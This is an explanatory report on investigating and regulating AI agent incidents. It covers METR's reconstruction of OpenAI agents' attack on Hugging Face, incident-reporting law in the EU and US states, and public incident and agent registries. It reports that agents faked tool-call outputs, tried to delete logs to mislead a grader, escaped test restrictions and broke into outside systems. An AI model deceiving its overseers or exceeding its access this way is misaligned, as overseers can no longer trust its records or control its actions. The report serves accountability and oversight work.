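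OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Perhaps the graders and monitors use other logs, or perhaps OpenAI means that nobody changed the stored entries after the software had written them. Neither report addresses the difference. METR's finding deserves more weight for now because METR gives specific examples of the false outputs.

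### How the investigators measured what was missing

Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity. When an agent's machine reset, recent entries disappeared, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended early.

Individual actions had no timestamps either. Each transcript had only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the rest in the time available. The investigators estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent happened to see the current time and interpolating between them. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. In about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was around nine hours.

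Missing activity is harder to estimate than missing times, because a missing transcript leaves no visible gap in the others. The investigators could measure it only because they had a second record, the message board, which OpenAI's systems had stored separately from the transcripts. An agent, or a script that an agent had started, must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would contain the action that led to it.

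To test this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the week of the attack, leaving out files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The results, as METR reports them, were:

- For 93 messages, the search found the exact action.
- For six more, it found the agent responsible but not the action.
- For one message, it found nobody.

From the 99 messages with a known author, the investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This figure measures whether the set included the right agents. They also concluded, mainly from the 93 exact matches, that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the board activity. This second figure measures how much of those agents' board activity survived in the record. With a sample of only 100, the true share behind the 93 matches could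 be anywhere from about 86% to 97% through chance alone.

A machine reset explains two of the six messages without a matching action. Both came from the same agent, which later mentioned in its reasoning seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Neither percentage covers everything the agents did. Actions that led to no message could not be matched to anything on the board, and some agents also communicated through other channels, though apparently much less. A separate estimate somewhat supports the higher figures, because it suggests that resets wiped out only 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

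The same kind of check had already exposed a much bigger gap. For their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack in their sample of board messages. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

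For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It chose them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. Someone with only the first 285 transcripts and no access to the message board would have missed most of the attack and had no good way of finding out.

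The board was an imperfect record. Agents had gained administrator access to the board's server about a week before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, and some had tried to edit or delete messages. METR saw no attempt succeed and thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, partly because they had little reason to, but it could not rule this out.

OpenAI had also never intended the board to exist. The agents built it for their own purposes, so investigators got a useful second record only by luck. An ordinary operator would need to find a second record elsewhere. The shoe shop, for example, could use its payment provider's ledger.

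### A participant as the analyst

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read all of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

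METR says that the agents that did the analysis might have misled it. It noticed no specific lie, but is not confident that it would have caught one.

Ordinary mistakes by the analysing agents were caught. One agent had overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first scan for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators found them only by following up a later scan and then running a dedicated search for tampering.

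GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. During the attack, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it temporary diagnostics, which left a false account in the victim's own records. The analysing agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysing agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first agent's write-up might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

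METR's staff and their Redwood colleague read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but the agents doing the analysis had usually chosen which parts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Nobody had that much time, and the investigators could not have covered this much material without AI help.

### The search for worse tampering

The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and for agents faking many tool calls for some larger goal. They found neither, but they acknowledge that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

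METR doubts that this happened because the tests it saw were far from tampering that erases its own traces. If agents had got that far, some of their intermediate attempts should have turned up too. The message board adds a little support, since agents generally shared their discoveries there and METR saw no message announcing such a success, although it did not search thoroughly.

This is a fairly good argument for the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents worked together, failed often and wrote down what they were trying to do. It would be much weaker for a single agent that had no one to share its methods with and did not mention them in its reasoning.

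## What must companies record and report, and to whom?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on records that OpenAI had kept and agreed to share. The law can require a company to keep logs, report incidents, or hand over data to an authority on request, rather than leave those decisions to the company. Each duty is weak without the others, because a regulator can't obtain a log that nobody kept and will rarely think to ask for one if nobody has reported an incident.

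As of early December 2026, the EU can demand incident reports and data from the developers of the most powerful models, but its logging rules have not taken effect. California's AI safety law requires incident reports but not logs of what agents do.

### Keeping logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the operator. Both must keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

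For most systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but does not specify their contents. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

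EU lawmakers postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Even then, the law would not require logs for the shoe shop's refund agent, because customer refunds are not on the list. Most coding and research agents are not on it either.

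A provider or operator that fails to keep the required logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Giving a national authority a false or incomplete answer carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no comparable logging duty. A developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the unredacted text for five years, but that text would reveal little about what an agent did on a given day.

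### Reporting incidents

Whether a company has to report depends mostly on how the law defines an incident. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

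In SB 53, the term "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

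| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
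| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

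Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the law's 72-hour deadline and definition of an incident as essentially the same as New York's.

Article 73 applies to little until the high-risk rules start. Once they do, an operator that identifies a serious incident will also have to report it, immediately telling the provider and then the authorities. The American state laws require only developers to report, so a business that runs an agent on a rented model doesn't have to report anything under them, whatever the agent does.

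Companies can also be penalized for some false statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements as well as missing reports.

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, which may be long after the agent acted. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. A 15-day deadline would have started in late September, and Anthropic might well have met it. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore has more time after an incident to report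 it.

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that existing laws apply only when an incident has certain effects. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees something alarming in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if it has no such effects.

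A separate 2022 law will eventually require critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law's detailed rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Handing over data

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer for breaching Article 55. It can impose the same fines on a developer that ignores a formal request or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer.

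The AI Office has started to use these powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' coverage, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' summer break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

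*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so Fischer and Presta's claim that the AI Office has already opened an investigation seems premature.

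It is unclear how far the Act applies inside a company's laboratory. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' reading fits the plain meaning of "testing" and "research" better. But the exemption would help a company less if its agent ran on a model already on sale, and it would be strange if a law about the risks of powerful models didn't apply when one of them attacked another company.

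National authorities will eventually be able to demand the logs of high-risk systems from their providers. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power to inspect an agent's transcripts. State attorneys general can use their general powers, as Alabama's did to subpoena OpenAI, but they first have to learn that something happened.

### Washington's voluntary measures

The White House has relied mostly on agreements and guidance. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for advanced AI). Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits.

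Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers "must immediately disclose" any incident in which their models played a part, and must quickly repair the damage. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to fill in failed to load. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

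At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A company that wants the government's goodwill will probably comply with the demand to report them anyway, but one that conceals an incident would not obviously be breaking any law.

On 16 October, NIST (the federal government's standards institute), the NSA (its signals intelligence agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to operators. They include collecting and retaining evidence, working with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of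 what the agents did and a root-cause analysis.

Its definition of an incident is much wider than those in the statutes. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident need not hurt anyone or affect anyone outside the company. The guidance gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example, so the shoe shop's unapproved €400 refund could qualify if the sum counts as significant. But the refund would fall outside the definition if a customer had tricked the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent would have been following someone's instructions.

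A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents under each law

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and an agent in internal use at OpenAI broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

**California.** Neither incident is known to have injured anyone or come close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause of SB 53 could apply. It could arguably apply to the Hugging Face incident, because the agents faked tool calls and tried to delete log files to mislead OpenAI's scorer during a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to provoke deception. But an automated scorer is arguably not part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". The deception must also show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and an attempt to cheat on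 a test may not show that.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, says California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Their reading seems the better one, although the agents' escape from their restrictions and two-day attack on a company are surely some evidence of increased risk. The case for reporting the Medicare breach is even weaker, because no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI.

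Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the law's narrowness a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

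The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but their definitions are so close to California's that the answer would probably have been the same. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold.

**The EU.** OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but it may not have had to. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the theft of a few datasets is hard to call serious harm to property. The argument that it had to report rests on the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Act's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also supports this argument, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

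OpenAI may also not have been required to file its report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with their own messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the wiki incident into any of the Act's four categories of harm. He thinks companies may report doubtful cases partly because the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also publicly promised to disclose more, which would have made a narrow reading of its reporting duties awkward.

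The same arguments apply to the Medicare breach. The agent's intrusion into a government server could count if a cybersecurity breach is enough, but it probably doesn't if the Act requires one of its four listed harms. Both break-ins happened after Article 55 began to apply in August 2025 but before the Commission gained its power to fine.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | Almost certainly no |
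| RAISE Act and SB 315, had they been in force | Probably no | Almost certainly no |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed; OpenAI notified the EU anyway | Disputed on the same grounds |
| AI Act, Article 73, had it been in force | No; the agents were not high-risk systems | No, for the same reason |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, had they existed | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary |

Even a much wider definition in these statutes would not have guaranteed that Australia found out about the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 10 September. But a report under these laws would have gone to Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and the deadlines would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. Australia's existing data-breach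 law would not have obliged it to either, because that law puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal data, which here would have been the victim.

The October practices come closest to covering this, since they include coordination with affected parties. They would also have applied earlier, in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That access was at least a near-miss under the federal definitions, and probably a control incident.

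### What an investigator needs from a report

A timely report may still do little to explain why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need, drawing on how aviation and other industries analyse accidents. It groups causes into system factors, such as training and the surrounding software; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent read; and what the paper calls cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out a plan incorrectly.

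The €400 refund could have had any of three causes. The shop might have accidentally removed the approval check when it changed its harness. A customer might have hidden an instruction in a complaint. Or the model might have read the rule but mistaken a customer's "approved" for a manager's. The payment provider's record would be the same in all three cases, though each needs a different remedy.

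To tell them apart, an investigator needs the text the model received, its reasoning, its tool calls, the logs of the other software components and a history of recent changes to those components. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full, timestamped records of this kind, along with details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. They caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

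They don't expect all of this to go into the first report. That report would contain the exact model and system version, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools, and activity logs with private details removed. The company would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request. In serious cases, it might also let them re-run the incident with the same version of the model.

SB 53 requires far less. Its reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. An official could learn from this that something had gone wrong, but could not check the company's explanation. The EU's Code of Practice comes much closer to what Ezell and colleagues want. It calls for the chain of events, the model involved, and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the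 inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed. But the company writes the analysis itself and does not have to submit the underlying logs with it.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the difference with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a deployed assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices explained what could happen, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. But without Copilot's logs and details of its defences, outsiders could not determine why it had followed the hidden instructions or whether the fix was adequate.

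The Hugging Face investigation supports the call for timestamps and full records, because the investigators had to work around missing timestamps and incomplete records. A rule specifying in advance what to record would have saved them much of that work.

### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

In the GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara argues that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosures, not through the reporting laws that already existed. Kara's proposals include mandatory reports of near misses; reporting rules that cover incidents during training, testing and internal use; more reliable attribution of agents; and rules on what data developers must preserve. Kara also recommends that governments require companies to fix the failures they find, and share the lessons across the industry.

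Judging by 2026, near misses are the most attractive of these, because OpenAI had several before the attack. They are also the most open to the objection that companies would report too much. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If companies reported every escape, officials could easily miss the important ones, much as OpenAI's staff missed important alerts from their own systems.

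A common severity scale would help, but the federal practices leave it to future work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and adopted one that includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

The EU's Code of Practice offers a compromise in which the company tracks near misses but reports only serious incidents. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code mentions them three times, and that under the Code they feed into a developer's own risk assessments and can oblige it to revise them. This spares the regulator a flood of reports but leaves the company to judge whether a pattern of near misses is worrying, and OpenAI's leaders had failed to see why the message board mattered. A regular summary with counts and a few worked cases might be better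 than either extreme.

The objections to preserving data are cost and confidentiality, because agent logs can be enormous and can contain customers' private information. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer when an incident needs investigation or the agent does something risky, such as handling money. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a developer has agreed to retain nothing, and suggest strict eligibility rules for such agreements. Business customers would be hard to persuade, having already pushed Anthropic into retreating from its 30-day rule.

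Analysing logs probably costs more than storing them. Reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack took roughly $400,000 of computing credit, so a regulator that receives complete logs will need a budget for this work. GovAI's preservation rule is also aimed at developers, so it would not cover the shoe shop's own logs. If the shop runs a downloaded model, the developer has nothing to preserve.

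Hoefer notes that a candid report could also help someone sue or prosecute the company, because it may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from competitors and journalists but not from the state's own lawyers. GovAI proposes trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. The difficulty is protecting the report without also protecting the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for a reckless test by being the first to report it.

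Hugging Face spent days fighting an intruder it couldn't identify, and better attribution could have shortened that time. Attribution should work reasonably well for agents that behave as intended, because they could carry a credential naming their operator. It is less promising for agents like OpenAI's, which attacked from someone else's machine with leaked credentials and would have had no reason to present their own. Investigators would still need the developer to search its records and recognise such agents as its own.

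## What do public registries of incidents and agents contain?

California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders need another source to learn what agents have done. Several public registries collect information about AI incidents or agents. Their entries come from press coverage, companies, users or, under an Ethereum blockchain standard called ERC-8004, signed transactions.

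| Registry | Who can add an entry | Who checks it | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a public source | Human editors | The editors |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that collects news articles | Language models | The OECD |
| EU database of high-risk systems | The provider; public bodies that use the system | National authorities, if they choose to | The provider, which must keep it up to date |
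| AI Agent Index | Its researchers | A second researcher | The researchers, including at a company's request |
| ERC-8004 reviews | Almost anyone with a blockchain account | A program, which checks only who is posting | The reviewer can withdraw a review; nobody can delete it |

### Incidents from press reports

A submission to the AI Incident Database must be based on a public document, such as a court filing, a company's disclosure or a news article. An editor decides whether the document describes a new event or one already listed, then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and doesn't rule on every claim. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" until a company admits the event or a court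 or regulator makes a finding. They can revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines it.

Under the guide, editors may not guess from a system's style or popularity which company built it. They label a system an agent only if there is evidence that it carried out several consequential steps through tools or delegated authority, whatever its maker calls it.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually isn't. An agent under test at AISI proposed malicious code, which would qualify because an outside maintainer refused it. An escape attempt that the test environment blocked usually wouldn't qualify, so the database is a poor guide to how often safeguards are needed.

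The shoe shop's €400 refund could qualify as an incident, since the agent caused a specific financial loss. But it would never get an entry, because nobody has published anything about it. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside private organisations are probably underrepresented, and that prominent companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and a company may have many entries only because it has many products.

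The OECD's monitor relies on the press even more heavily. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models select the events that count as incidents (actual harm) or hazards (potential harm), and another model writes each summary from three articles. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and around 30. The published method doesn't require a person to check any entry, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the information.

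The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the model writes the summary when the event enters the database. An article that appears later is likely to become a separate event. This could explain why the OECD's entry on the Replit agent reports permanent data loss. If the earliest articles repeated the agent's statement that the data were unrecoverable, the mistake would have stayed in the summary even after it became known that Lemkin had recovered the data.

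Both registries are useful for finding documents about a known event but much less useful for measuring trends. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and describes which are getting more or less coverage, not which kinds of incident are becoming more or less common. The two registries' counts also can't be added together, because a near miss is an "incident" in one database and may be a "hazard" in the other. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* argued in 2024 that such conflicting definitions made comparison difficult.

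The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes the organization's common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its designers reduced 88 possible criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the AI system's connection to the harm. The framework would make reports easier to compare, but not more likely to be true. The OECD is still developing a way for people to submit reports directly.

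### What companies disclose about their systems

The EU's database of high-risk systems will contain entries that companies write themselves. Under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, a provider must register a system intended for one of the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, before putting it on the market. The entry covers the provider, the system's purpose, roughly how it works, where it is available, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private operators generally don't have to. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

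None of this describes what a system did on a particular day. A rejected job applicant could find out that a hiring agent exists and which company is responsible for it. That would help with attribution, but it wouldn't show how the agent handled any application. The database will contain little until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and even then it will not cover refund agents like the shoe shop's.

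The AI Agent Index covers more ordinary products, and its researchers write the entries. For the latest edition, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were sufficiently agentic, prominent and publicly available. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each from websites, documentation, papers and demos, but did not test how any agent behaved. A second researcher reviewed every entry.

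They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. So most entries are an outsider's reading of company documents, and the company has neither confirmed nor disputed that reading.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across the 30 agents, or 56%. The share was 66% for the tools that businesses use to build and run their own agents, the category closest to the shoe shop's. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and only four had a safety document about the agent itself instead of the model it runs on. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot's agent each had it in one.

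An empty field doesn't mean that the company did no testing. The researchers write "None found" when they found nothing and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Incident databases can't easily make this distinction, since nobody can confirm that an agent has had no incidents.

The index also excludes agents that companies use only internally, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal would not have been eligible.

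### Agents on a blockchain

Some developers want agents from different companies to hire and pay each other without a trusted intermediary. ERC-8004, which went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, is meant to help an agent decide whether to deal with a stranger. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three registries, each run by a smart contract:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number in the form of a transferable token. The token links to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and how to reach it.
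- **Reputation.** Clients post scores, with optional labels and a link to supporting evidence. Anyone can attach a response to a review.
- **Validation.** An agent can ask an independent checker to assess its work, for example by running the job again, and the checker posts a verdict.

Suppose the shoe shop registers its refund agent, and an account gives the agent a score of 100 with the label "refund". The signed entry shows that whoever controls that account posted the score, and that nobody has altered it since. The account also can't be one that the shop registered as the agent's owner or operator, because the contract rejects reviews from those accounts.

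But the entry doesn't establish whether the reviewer bought shoes from the shop, whether the shop paid a refund, how much it paid, or whether a person approved the refund. The reviewer could link to proof of payment, but the contract wouldn't check it. If the shop paid refunds in cryptocurrency, the ledger could at least confirm that money had moved. But the shop pays in euros through its payment provider, so the ledger doesn't record the payment. A customer who received an unapproved €400 would also have good reason to give the agent full marks, so the error might improve its rating.

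The standard's designers knew about the oracle problem. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check whether an agent's registered web domain belonged to it, "to avoid the involvement of an oracle network". The later text acknowledges that cryptography can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

The drafts also required an agent to authorise a client before that client could leave a review. This would have reduced spam but let operators block reviews from unhappy customers. The deployed version lets almost anyone post, which stops operators from blocking critical reviews but makes fake praise easier to post.

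In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review made up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two other blockchains that use the same kind of contract.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
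| Reviews with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. Some have innocent explanations, since a platform may register thousands of identities and give them to its users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) summarises results from Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations and little activity. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with 2026 data, reports signs of mass registration and argues that "a registry entry is only as meaningful as the cost of creating one".

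The reviews are worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, because one cryptocurrency exchange might fund many strangers, so the percentages could be too high. But the largest groups also gave similar scores with the same labels to long lists of agents, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of transfer that agents' dollar-based payments require, so very few of the others can have paid an agent that way.

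Even honest scores can be meaningless when averaged, because reviewers use the same field for ratings out of five, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Averages are also cheap to change. One extra top rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of under six cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

The standard's designers did warn readers not to average reviews from unknown accounts, and they expected other services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. By the end of their study, nobody had deployed the validation registry, the part of the standard most likely to produce independent evidence, on any of the three blockchains. They recommend tying each review to a payment or an attested task and limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder.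 That would make fake reviews more expensive, but proof of payment would not show what the agent did.

### Reports from users

Users see many failures that never reach the press. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had missed the problem in testing and withdrew the update about a week later, after many complaints online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for permanent systems that collect users' reports about a particular AI product, look for patterns and trigger action.

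Their model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One report of a heart problem after a vaccination proves little, since people also develop heart problems for other reasons, but an unusually high number of reports justifies an investigation. Similarly, one customer's complaint that the shoe shop's agent refused a valid refund might be a misunderstanding, while 200 similar complaints in a week would suggest a fault. A formal system could also catch problems that are too dull or affect too few people to spread on social media.

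Counting complaints works best for failures that are frequent and annoy the person affected, so it would miss the €400 refund.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses public posts instead of a dedicated reporting system to find incidents. The researchers searched over 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 for signs of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI system's developers or operators did not intend. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

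The difference makes it less likely that growing interest in the subject explains the whole increase. Growing use of agents might explain much of the rest. Nobody can calculate a rate from the 698 incidents without knowing how many tasks agents performed.

The transcripts were either share links or screenshots. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own website, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider these impossible to fake. Screenshots are easier to alter, but they cover more of what agents do because they can show work outside a chat window. The stronger evidence is therefore mostly about chatbots. Even a genuine link shows only what the system wrote, not what it did. The researchers also removed usernames to protect people's privacy, which makes it harder for anyone else to follow up with witnesses.

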